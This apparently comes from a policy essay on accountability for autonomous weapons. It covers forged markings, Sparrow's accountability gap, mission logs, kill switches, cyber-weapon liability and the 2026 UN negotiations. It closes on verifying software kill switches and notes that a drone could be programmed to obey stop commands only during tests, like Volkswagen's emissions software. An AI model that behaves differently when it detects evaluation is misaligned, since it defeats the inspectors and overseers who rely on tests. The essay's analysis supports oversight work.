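Digital watermarks in AI models have a similar weakness. Research from 2025 and 2026 generally finds that they survive routine changes, such as light retraining, much better than deliberate removal attempts by someone with a full copy of the model. A soldier who captures an intact drone may have such a copy.

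### Forged marks and false flags

Suppose armies A and B are equally likely to have carried out an attack, and investigators find A's mark in the wreckage. A's attacks leave a readable mark half the time, and B forges A's mark in 1 percent of its attacks. Out of 100 attacks by each army, 50 leave a genuine A mark and one leaves a forged one, so A's mark is genuine 98 percent of the time. If B forges it in 25 percent of its attacks, A's mark is genuine only 67 percent of the time.

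B has the most to gain from forging a mark when governments and courts trust it. A treaty that made marks compulsory would probably increase that trust and make a convincing forgery more useful. The treaty could also help A deny responsibility for an attack. If A is known for marking all its drones, it can launch an unmarked one and argue that the drone must belong to somebody else.

Hackers have already forged evidence of this kind. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of the file matched earlier malware from a North Korean group, which looked like strong evidence against North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that this part did not fit the rest of the program and concluded that somebody had copied it to mislead them, but the first false leads had already spread. In 2020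 the United States charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack.

A captured or purchased drone has genuine paint, serial numbers and parts no matter who launches it, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to forge any marks. The Geran reported in Dubai would be an example, though there is no sign that anyone meant to deceive. To identify who launched such a drone, investigators would need evidence from outside the wreck, such as radar tracks, intercepted orders or satellite images of the launch site.

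A signed mission file would be harder to misuse, because a captor could not sign a new mission without the owner's key. The captor could still replace the software that checks signatures and launch the drone on an unsigned mission, but then the wreck would contain no valid signature implicating the owner. The remaining risk is that someone steals the key. An army confronted with its own signature could claim this had happened, and investigators would need its records of who had access to the key to test that claim.

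## What switches and marks add to accountability

Many philosophers and lawyers doubt that anyone would have to answer for a wrongful attack by an autonomous weapon, even if everyone knew whose weapon it was. If they are right, better marks would help investigators identify the army that the weapon belonged to, but not a person to hold responsible.

### The accountability gap

The best-known version of this argument comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine made no targeting error and had reasons for what it did, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly face one here runs as follows:

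1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can typically bear just responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot bear it, because they neither controlled nor predicted the machine's choice.
3. The commander cannot bear it, for the same reason.
4. The machine cannot bear it, because nobody can punish a machine.
5. There is no other candidate, so the army may not use the weapon.

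Sparrow bases the opening premise on respect for the enemy. He argues that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that an army that cannot tell them treats its enemies "like vermin". The premise allows for accidents, since it rules out only weapons whose victims typically die without anyone being responsible.

Sparrow gives two reasons not to blame the programmers. The maker may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes picks wrong targets, in which case the buyer accepts the risk. And blaming programmers for a machine that learns from experience would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He thinks a machine could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy.

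The argument depends most on the premise about the commander. Sparrow accepts that commanders are responsible for artillery shells that land off target, because they took that risk by firing. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is more like a child soldier, who can make choices that the commander does not control but is too young to be blamed for them.

That comparison fits very few of the weapons that states are discussing. Sparrow's machines have something like beliefs and desires, which they revise as they learn. The GGE's definition does not require these, and it covers a weapon as simple as Harpy. Sparrow concedes that existing weapons remain "analogous to other long-range weapons that may go awry". The artillery comparison therefore holds for Harpy, and the commander can bear responsibility. Weapons that recognise targets with a trained model are harder to predict,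 but they still have nothing like a child's will.

A legal version of the argument does not depend on what the machine's mind is like. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that a person who launches an autonomous weapon is directly guilty of its unlawful attack only if that person meant to commit a crime. Command responsibility, which makes commanders guilty of crimes they should have prevented, meets four obstacles:

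- A machine cannot form criminal intent, so it commits no crime for the commander to answer for.
- The commander may not know that an unlawful attack is coming.
- The commander cannot punish a machine, and may be unable to prevent an attack that happens too fast.
- The commander lacks effective control whenever communications fail or the weapon outpaces its operator.

Civil lawsuits offer victims little more. In the United States, the military is immune from suits over combat and over acts committed abroad, and contractors share much of that protection when they build to the government's specifications. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among the states that raised the accountability gap at UN talks in May 2025.

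### Replies to the argument

The strongest reply is that the state is responsible. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, is the conduct of the state, even if they exceed their orders. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that this holds regardless of "who or what" carried out the action.

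In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had killed more than 40 British sailors in the Corfu Channel. The court never established who laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. Albania did not pay compensation until the 1990s. Human Rights Watch accepts that assigning responsibility to a state would be relatively easy, but objects that this punishes no individual and so does less to deter future commanders.

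A second group of replies keeps the blame on people. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander in Sparrow's case still had control because the commander chose whether to activate the weapon. This justifies blaming a commander for a reckless launch, but not for launching a well-tested weapon over apparently empty sea and hitting a boat that nobody could have expected. Blame depends on what the commander knew, or should have known, at launch.

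International courts differ on what commanders must have known to be liable for their subordinates' crimes. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that superiors are liable only if they had information that put them on notice. "The knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice," they wrote. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) also covers military commanders who "should have known". Malik and colleagues conclude that a prosecutor at the ICC could argue that a commander who knew a weapon's documented limits should have foreseen its errors, but could not cite Blaškić in support.

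The ICC normally requires intent and knowledge, while the Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. An officer who launched a weapon known to confuse ambulances with army trucks would therefore probably have been easier to convict at the tribunal than at the ICC.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by looking at the whole military chain of command instead of a single culprit. One officer buys the weapon, another approves its use in a region, and another plans the mission, and each can answer for their own decision. Devitt's proposed advance control directive would put these decisions in writing. Schulzke's answer is sensible when someone in the chain decided badly, but it does not help when people die even though everyone decided reasonably.

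*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether such a case is a scandal, since we do not assume that somebody is responsible for every event. It suggests that the real issue may be how a society distributes risk. Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen, so the disagreement is about whether blameless deaths would become typical. That depends on how often these weapons err and how well their users can predict the errors, and there is too little public evidence to tell.

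Some governments hold that existing law is enough, and Russia and the United States have opposed new binding rules on that ground. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said in September 2026 that the GGE's references to human judgement and control create no standards beyond existing IHL. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS does require states to ensure individual accountability and to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents, but internal mechanisms are weak because each army would investigate itself.

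States can also lower the standard they hold their commanders to. According to Human Rights Watch, a January 2026 Pentagon memo apparently removed the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer who launched a weapon without that ability would then break no department rule, which makes discipline less likely even though IHL is unchanged.

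Stop Killer Robots maintains in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That is too strong for states, which are responsible for their armies whether or not anyone controlled the weapon, but much closer to the truth for individuals. The gap in accountability is mainly in punishing people for errors that nobody intended, and it widens as the errors become harder to foresee.

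### From an attack to a consequence

For an individual to face consequences, investigators have to establish a chain of facts, and each safeguard helps with a different part of it.

| Step | Identifying mark | Log | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the weapon | Helps directly | Helps if the memory survives | No help, and a self-destruct device may destroy the evidence |
| Identify the state behind it | Helps, unless someone forged the mark or captured the weapon | A signed mission file can confirm it | No help |
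| Find the unit and the person | Helps only if the army opens its records of who received the weapon | Can help a great deal | Little help, though it implies that somebody was in a position to stop the attack |
| Prove that person's state of mind | No help | Can show what the person saw and was warned about | Can make a failure to act part of the case |
| Bring the person before a body with power to punish | No help | No help | No help |

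Malik and colleagues similarly divide the evidence into whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and stress that a finding on one does not imply a finding on another. The technical evidence on Stuxnet, for example, is strong, but some sixteen years after its discovery, no record of the deployment order or the unit that carried it out has become public.

Some invented figures illustrate how much marks and logs could each add. Suppose that without them, investigators identify the weapon in 50 percent of wrongful attacks, the state in 80 percent of those cases, and the responsible person in 30 percent of the cases where they know the state. They prove the required state of mind for 10 percent of the people they identify, and a court can reach 10 percent of those. That gives 12 convictions per 10,000 wrongful attacks. Good marks that raised the rates for identifying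 the weapon and the state to 90 and 95 percent would give about 26. If logs also doubled the rate for finding the person and tripled the rate for proving state of mind, there would be about 154.

Marks seem much more useful for identifying the state behind an attack. With the same figures, they raise the share of attacks that investigators can trace to a state from 40 percent to about 86 percent. A government therefore has good reason to demand marks if it wants to expose another state's false denial, though it will probably be disappointed if it wants to jail commanders.

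Kill switches and watermarks don't give a court power over anyone. In 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian commanders and officials over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe they were responsible, but Russia is not a member of the court and refuses to hand them over.

Malik and colleagues suggest requiring a government to notify a committee of its own legislature within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber weapon that might affect civilian infrastructure. The committee could question in private the officials who reviewed the weapon, since it is harder to keep false testimony consistent than to write a false report.

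Existing law is the obstacle. The team compared six oversight bodies, in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude specific ongoing operations. Governments could extend the idea to drones without a treaty. But legislators answer to their own voters, so they would probably do little for foreign victims, and countries without independent legislatures would gain nothing.

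### What a log can prove

A useful log would hold the mission file (with its permitted area and types of target), the images the weapon acted on, the label its software gave the target, every alert sent to the operator, and every command received, all timestamped.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) examines the EU's AI Act, which does not cover military systems. Under the Act, high-risk systems must record events automatically, companies must keep the logs for at least six months, and authorities can demand access. But except for remote biometric identification, the Act sets no minimum for what the logs must contain. An army under a similar rule could comply with a log that listed only take-off and impact.

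*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* also distinguishes between dividing responsibility among people and proving which component caused an output. A log might show that the software labelled a water truck as a rocket launcher without showing whether the cause was, for example, poor training images or a dirty lens. Investigators would need to rerun an exact copy of the software on the stored images. If clean images of the same truck produced the same label, the fault would lie in the software, and every weapon with that version would share it.

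Logs can help even more with later incidents. Human Rights Watch asked in 2015 whether one machine's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about that machine only or about every machine with the same programming. If a log recorded the software version and a serial number showed which other weapons carried it, it would be hard to argue that the notice covered only one machine. A commander who sent out the same version after two reports of water trucks mistaken for launchers would have had the kind of information that the Blaškić judges required.

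A commander who never receives a report can more easily claim ignorance, which gives armies a reason not to read their logs. A duty to keep logs should therefore come with a duty to review them and report errors, including harmless ones. The GGE's clause on investigations covers only incidents that may involve violations, so it would not cover an attack on an empty truck, even if that attack revealed a flaw that could lead to a violation.

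The owner may also alter a log. To guard against this, the weapon's computer or the command post could compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and send it to a neutral body soon after the mission. If the owner later produced an edited file, its code would not match the one sent. The fingerprint need not reveal the log's contents, but it would not expose a log that was false from the start, and it cannot force the owner to release the file.

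In the Corfu Channel case, the judges allowed Britain more room to rely on inference because Albania had exclusive control of the direct evidence. An international court could do the same when a state refuses to unlock a log. A criminal court could not easily do so, because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and the accused may have no power to unlock the file.

The GGE came close to addressing this. The ICRC (2026) noted that the July 2026 draft still required "traceability" in how the weapons operate, but the final text omits the word.

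### A strike on a clinic

Suppose army A sends a munition to search ten square kilometres for rocket launchers. The munition's software mistakes a water truck beside a clinic for a launcher, and the explosion kills six patients. A and its enemy, B, both fly drones in the area, and A denies involvement.

If the munition has no safeguard, investigators find an engine and some circuit boards that anyone could have bought. They may eventually identify A by comparing many wrecks, as they did with the Shahed, but by then A will have spent months blaming B. Nobody outside A's army can tell which unit launched the munition or whether it was meant to hit the clinic.

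With only a kill switch, the operator might recognise the clinic in time and stop the attack, saving the six patients. That is better than anything an investigation can achieve afterwards. If the operator does not stop it, the wreck still does not show whose weapon it was. A's own officers know somebody could have intervened, but outsiders have no way to find out.

**An identifying mark only.** A fragment carries A's national mark and a serial number. A can still claim that B captured the munition, but it would have to explain when and where. The clinic's government can now bring a claim against A, and UN investigators can name A in a report. A replies that the munition malfunctioned. The mark cannot help test that claim, because it would look the same if an officer had targeted the clinic on purpose. A's prosecutors could quickly match the serial number to a unit if they wanted to.

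Suppose the munition has a switch and a mark, and its log is preserved. A opens the log a year later, under a treaty rule. The munition picked the truck 12 seconds before impact and alerted its operator, whose video was frozen for eight of those seconds. The operator was also supervising 15 other munitions. The clinic was on A's own list of protected sites, but the mission planner had not excluded it from the search area. The unit's files also contain two earlier reports of the same software mistaking water trucks for launchers.

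With only four seconds of usable video, the operator has a good defence. The planner and whoever kept the software in service after the two reports face harder questions. If the log had instead shown 90 seconds of clear video with a red cross in view, the operator would have a serious case to answer, even though the switch and the mark would be the same.

The log makes a fair decision possible, but somebody still has to make it. If the clinic's country belongs to the ICC, the court would have jurisdiction over a war crime committed there, even by citizens of a non-member state, but it would depend on other states to arrest them. A negligent planner might not have committed a war crime. In that case, only A could discipline the planner, and the victims' families would depend on a claim against A as a state.

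### When a switch creates a fault

A working kill switch expands what the duty to cancel an unlawful attack can require of people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that an autonomous system may operate without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. Someone who cannot stop a weapon does not breach the duty by failing to stop it, but someone who sees the red cross emblem and does not use a working switch may well breach it.

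The switch also removes some of the obstacles that Human Rights Watch described. A usable stop command gives the commander more effective control over the weapon. The commander also has a human subordinate again, the operator, who may have committed a crime if they deliberately let the munition hit the clinic. The commander could then be liable for failing to prevent or punish that crime, without anyone having to treat the machine as a criminal.

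Holding officers responsible for failing to use a switch, but not for lacking one, can encourage armies to choose weapons that nobody can stop, because those carry the least legal risk. The remedy is to treat the launch itself as the fault when an army could feasibly have kept a stop command and chose not to. The existing duty of precaution provides some basis for this, but a treaty requiring switches would make that basis much clearer.

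The opposite danger is that the army blames whoever was sitting at the screen. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator nearest to a complex automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators concluded from a related reading that there was plenty, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed "human error" in a headline. The president's commission recommended better control-room design, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have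 been a minor incident.

In another example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But Elish's concept does not excuse everyone. Federal investigators found that this driver had been looking at a phone, and Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Elish chose cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often blame falls on the wrong person.

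There is still a serious risk that operators of autonomous weapons will be blamed for the weapons' failures, because armies have strong reasons to defend an expensive system and junior soldiers have little power to resist. The reprimand that an Army board recommended after the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 may be an example, if Hawley's doubts about it are right. An operator who supervises 16 munitions and has four seconds to judge each one adds almost nothing to safety, but the army can still blame that operator when a strike goes wrong.

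The timing condition allows a fairer test of whether an operator is to blame for a missed stop. Before assigning blame, an inquiry should establish from the log how long the operator had and what was on the screen, and compare this with what trained operators manage in realistic tests. If most of them would have failed too, the fault lies with whoever designed or assigned the task. Without a log, a compulsory switch could easily make accountability worse, because there would be proof that the operator had a button but no evidence of whether it was any use.

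### Cyber weapons as a hard case

Autonomous cyber weapons make every step in the chain of accountability harder. They leave no wreck to recover, can copy themselves far beyond their target, and often carry deliberately false marks. Stuxnet, for example, carried valid digital signatures made with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous cyber weapon as one that selects its own targets and actions within a state's authorisation, without a person approving each one. It proposes a treaty clause under which a state that authorises deployment answers for the resulting harm "regardless of whether a human operator was involved in any individual targeting decision". Victims would not have to identify the officer responsible or prove intent.

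The proposal avoids the demanding "effective control" test, which courts use to decide whether a state is responsible for a particular operation by an outside group. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that financing, organising and equipping the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and even selecting their targets, did not make the United States responsible for their violations. Applied to machines, the test might let a state escape responsibility by showing that it did not control each action. Nayak and colleagues argue that the test is irrelevant to a weapon fielded by the state's own cyber command, because the conduct of a state organ counts as the state's own. They are right, so for a state's own forces the clause mostly restates existing law.

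The exceptions are less convincing. The clause covers harm from actions "within the parameters" of the state's authorisation. A state could avoid responsibility only by showing both that the weapon was under sufficient human control when deployed and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed parameters. But the clause may not cover actions outside the parameters at all. If a state authorised a program to attack one country's banks and it spread to hospitals worldwide, the state could avoid responsibility under a literal reading of the clause, whereas existing law holds a state responsible for an organ that exceeds its orders. Removing the words "within the parameters" would be better.

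To decide whether human control was sufficient, Nayak and colleagues score a weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state understands it (U), can predict it (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit it afterwards (A):

control score = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

A weapon gets no credit for auditing if no log of its actions survives. It gets full credit only if a body outside the unit that used the weapon can review the log. A stop command gets half credit if it depends on a channel that may be unavailable.

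The pass mark rises with the chance that the target is civilian, from 0.875 when that chance is 85 percent to 0.98 when it is certain. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven real operations between 0.19 and 0.66, so all of them failed. A hypothetical, carefully governed defensive system scored 0.91, which would pass against some mixed targets but not against a hospital. When three instances of a language model scored the same cases, the hypothetical system received 0.80 to 0.82, below the pass mark. Nayak and colleagues disclose this and describe their weights as illustrative. The scores are useful as a checklist, but they are far too unreliable to decide whether a state owes billions in compensation.

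Some of the cases are also doubtful. WannaCry, the ransomware that hit British hospitals in 2017, is on the list even though the attackers' motive was apparently financial. It had a kill switch, which Nayak and colleagues describe as an accidental leftover from debugging. An outside security researcher triggered it by registering a web address that the program checked, and WannaCry stopped spreading. The team's highest-scoring case, the Chinese intrusion campaign Volt Typhoon, may not be autonomous at all, since Microsoft's 2023 account described people typing commands by hand.

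The clause's best feature is that it puts the burden of proof on the state. To use the exception, a state would need a log showing how the weapon had behaved, so it would have a reason to preserve one. The same rule would work for drones, and would have given army A a reason to preserve its log before anybody asked.

None of this helps until someone establishes which state was behind the attack, and Nayak and colleagues say they assume this has been done. NotPetya shows the limits of good attribution without a court. This Russian malware spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. The United States charged six Russian intelligence officers in 2020, but Russia still denies involvement and no international court has heard a claim. Nayak and colleagues also want a rule barring accusations based on secret evidence that the accused state cannot test.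 That would be fair to the accused, but much of the best evidence about cyber attacks belongs to intelligence agencies, which seldom publish it.

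## Writing the requirement into law and checking compliance

A state that wants others to fit kill switches needs a text that requires them to, and a way to find out whether they have complied. The single clause on deactivation in the GGE's draft is the beginning of such a text, but states have agreed nothing about checking compliance.

### The deactivation clause from draft to final report

In December 2025 the deactivation clause was in a list of measures that states "should" take, and its "and/or" let them choose between timely deactivation and an automatic device. The clause was shorter by the time the chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes it as the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon. On 1 September the United Arab Emirates welcomed a version under which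 a weapon could be deactivated or neutralized "in a timely manner", according to the United Nations transcript.

The shorter wording may have been slightly stricter. In the December text, "timely" described only deactivation, so a munition with a six-hour timer complied even if its operator urgently wanted to stop it sooner. If "timely" in the shorter wording also covers neutralization, it is harder to argue that this munition complies when a ceasefire begins in the second hour. But states could still choose just one safeguard, and "timely" was not defined.

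The United States and China both proposed replacements that day.

| Version | What states would do | Main qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Ensure timely deactivation, an automatic device, or both | "should" |
| Wording under debate on 1 September 2026 | Ensure that people can deactivate or neutralize the weapon in time | "can" |
| US proposal | Neutralize or deactivate a weapon that no longer serves its military purpose; separately, be able to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement | "to the extent feasible" |
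| Chinese proposal | Build in deactivation and self-destruction during development | "appropriate", "as needed" |

The American delegation objected to "timely" because IHL sets no abstract time limit on how long a weapon may operate. It took its replacement wording from the CCW's mines protocol. Splitting the clause in two was an improvement because a weapon left lying in a field needs a different remedy from one diving at the wrong truck, and the American text would have required both remedies.

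The weakness is the word "feasible". The delegation itself said, correctly, that both measures are "at times not feasible", but feasibility depends on when it is judged. If it is judged at the moment of attack, intervention is infeasible for a drone built without a radio receiver, and its owner can comply by doing nothing. If it is judged during design, the army has to explain why it left the receiver out. The American wording allows either reading. China's wording rightly puts the duty at the design stage, but it lets the developer decide what is needed. A clause combining China's timing with the two American measures would have been better than either, but neither state suggested it.

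States also disagreed about whether the listed measures should be mandatory. Israel wanted the list to begin with measures that "can include, where appropriate, the following", and Australia said it could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances. Earlier that afternoon the ICRC had argued that the measures were already a minimum. They set no maximum area or duration, and the deactivation clause required only that a user be able to stop the weapon. This is a strong argument, because it is hard to see what a weaker duty would require. But it does not fully address interceptors that fly for a few seconds, where the ability to stop the weapon has no practical value.

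The group adopted its final report, which UNODA (2026) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on the night of 4 September. Some version of the deactivation clause probably survived. Türkiye's closing statement, made a few hours before adoption, refers to a nearby measure on mission parameters as part of the agreed text, and Human Rights Watch does not list deactivation among the things removed in the last round. Neither source quotes the clause, so it is unclear whether it kept the word "timely" or added the American phrase "to the extent feasible".

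The text is not legally binding, whatever its wording. The group's task was to write elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", and it could only recommend that the review conference endorse them. France reminded delegations on 3 September that the text is not a treaty, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye stated for the record that even the sentences containing "must" only restate duties that each state already has. A state that fields an autonomous weapon without a kill switch therefore does not breach the report, though using the weapon may still breach IHL.

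### Acting with care and being able to act

The drafting dispute stemmed from a disagreement about what control requires. Ireland proposed that people should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this seemed to contradict the notion of autonomy, and gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which a person cannot call off the attack.

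Norway, in the same United Nations transcript, read the Irish proposal more narrowly, to mean that if the law requires a judgment at some moment, people must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that moment. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If the rule requires only care, a commander who planned diligently has met it, whatever the weapon could do afterwards.

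Pakistan's distinction between a duty of care and a duty of capacity matters for kill switches because only the duty of care can end at launch. Finland is right about the point of no return, but a rule could require manufacturers to state where that point lies and apply the duty of capacity until then. Finland also suggested that a weapon's own software could abort later than any person could, but this is true only when the software can recognise the reason to abort.

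A weapon outside the GGE's characterization would need no kill switch, so the rule's scope matters as much as its strength. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning's session, Norway understood the exclusion to cover a weapon sent after one vehicle with a known licence plate, or after "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". A weapon sent after three named fighters in different parts of the battlefield would count as autonomous. Several states wanted the exclusion to apply only if the attackers had also determined the moment or circumstances of the engagement. China objected that weapons set off by something other than their operators have existed since the First World War, and that those operators never know when that will happen. Under the chair's final reading, a missile sent after a chosen formation stays outside the rule, although its operator may need to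 recall it.

### What the last round removed

Human Rights Watch reports that the final text dropped the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text also lost its references to design and development and a mention of ethical considerations, and it narrowed the applicable law from international law to IHL. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", but does not say which state pressed for which change. Austria gave a similar account in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later. It complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

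The four terms were added between the December and July drafts. The chair's revision of 3 September dropped "explainable", and the other three were gone within two days. The chair explained that some delegations did not regard such terms as agreed language under IHL. Australia had proposed putting "adequately" in front of them to get around this objection. Ukraine considered the requirements common sense because anyone responsible for a weapon wants it to be reliable and predictable.

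By dropping "traceable", the group gave up the nearest thing it had to a duty to keep logs. These drafts never included a duty to mark autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, Britain explained on 2 September that the term is "generally not about tracing a weapon system back to an accountable decision maker" and concerns reconstructing the data and logic behind a system's output. A speaker from Nottingham University defined it as "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors", which is what a log does.

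Removing the words "design and development" may weaken a kill switch requirement more than any change to the deactivation clause. A commander can shorten a mission or shrink its area on the day, but cannot add a stop command to a weapon that has no receiver. Developers decide during design whether to include one, before a duty that covers only use would apply.

### Two more years

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 parties, or about 55 percent. Their support made little difference to the outcome because the CCW decides by consensus, so a single firm objection can block a decision.

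The Seventh Review Conference ended early on Saturday 21 November after five days. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. A group of experts will have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

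Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument "is still open", according to A News. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution, supported by 163 states the month before, that called for negotiating an instrument. The new mandate is to develop the instrument itself, not just formulate its elements as the old one required, which is progress. But the states that blocked a binding mandate in November can also block a binding result in 2028.

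Their reasons differ. Russia told the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies in full, that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose the form. But during the drafting, Russia asked the group to restore language from 2019 on considering the risks of losing control of a system and of terrorists acquiring one.

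The United States holds that the existing rules on attacks always require a responsible human chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. Anything further depends on the circumstances. The delegation wanted some of the text to be firmer, and objected that it is not enough for someone merely to be able to limit a weapon's effects. The argument for leaving further requirements to the circumstances is that a detailed rule written now could forbid weapons that turn out to be lawful and more accurate than the alternatives.

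Türkiye is not a party to the 1977 Additional Protocol I and resisted wording taken from it. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the group's work is neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

Supporters of a treaty answer that relying on existing law produces what Austria called "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". They can also argue that a treaty would settle whether the existing duty to take precautions requires a kill switch. A reluctant state can now deny that it does.

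Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after consensus talks there had failed. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those bans. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could require much stricter kill switches, but it would probably not bind the states that make most of the weapons.

### China's criterion

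China has proposed using the switch to define what is forbidden. In a 2022 working paper for the GGE, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and gave the unacceptable kind five basic characteristics:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes at any point in its task;
- nobody can terminate it once it has started;
- its effects are indiscriminate;
- it can learn and develop beyond what people expect of it.

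If a weapon is unacceptable only when it has all five characteristics, removing any one makes it acceptable. The easiest to remove is the impossibility of termination. If a manufacturer adds a stop command to a munition that has all five, the munition becomes acceptable, although it will attack the same wrong targets unless its operator stops it. With the invented figures used earlier, the operator would prevent fewer than half of those attacks, and about 14 percent under heavy jamming.

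The criterion is also hard to apply. If it is read literally, the forbidden class may be empty, because fuel and batteries run out and almost no weapon is impossible to terminate. China itself told the GGE in September that some small weapons deactivate automatically after they are disconnected. If the test is instead whether anybody could stop the weapon in the actual conditions, the same drone could become forbidden when the enemy turns on a jammer and stop being forbidden when the jamming ends.

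China's idea has some merit, because a ban on weapons that nobody can stop is simple and would push manufacturers to install switches, as advocates of kill switches want. But it joins the tests with "and", so adding a stop command takes a weapon out of the ban. If each characteristic were a separate ground for prohibition, a munition with indiscriminate effects would stay forbidden with or without a stop command. The GGE's draft came closer to this. It prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, and it listed deactivation separately, so fitting a switch did not exempt a weapon from the prohibition.

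China's comments on the September text, like its criterion, put more weight on the kill switch than on limits set beforehand. China supported human control as a core element and accepted a clause on deactivation, but it called limits on scale, duration and geographical scope "quite limiting" and wanted to keep only the reference to types of target. The earlier arithmetic on limits and stop commands supports putting more weight on the limits.

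### National policy and political promises

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is still the most detailed public national policy. It binds Pentagon staff, but the Pentagon can rewrite it, and by early December the Pentagon had not published the update ordered in June. The directive gives other states and victims no right to complain.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. It says states should have safeguards against failures, including the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems".

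The declaration's sentence on deactivation commits its signatories to less than it seems to. It mentions deactivation only as an example of a response, and the declaration has no legal force and provides for no inspections. The sentence is also too narrow because it covers only malfunctions. Suppose a munition keeps searching for targets after a ceasefire, or attacks a bus because the bus was carrying troops when the mission began. In both cases the circumstances have changed but the weapon is working as its makers intended, so the sentence does not apply. The declaration is more useful as evidence that many governments already regard the ability to switch off a military system as normal good practice, which makes it harder for them to call a binding version unreasonable.

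### Inspecting a switch made of software

Arms control has mostly dealt with objects that inspectors can count. For decades, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and compared the missiles there with declared numbers. A kill switch is harder to verify because it may be a few lines of code, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave.

Inspectors could start by picking drones at random from a state's stock, launching them and sending the stop command. The size of the stock hardly affects the chance of finding a faulty one. If 10 percent of the drones have no working switch, testing 30 gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 percent are faulty, the chance falls to 26 percent, and inspectors would need to test about 300 drones to raise it to 95 percent.

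But software can behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly only during the test. An army could program a drone to obey the stop command on a test range and ignore it near the front. Inspectors would have to choose the test site and conditions themselves, and include jamming.

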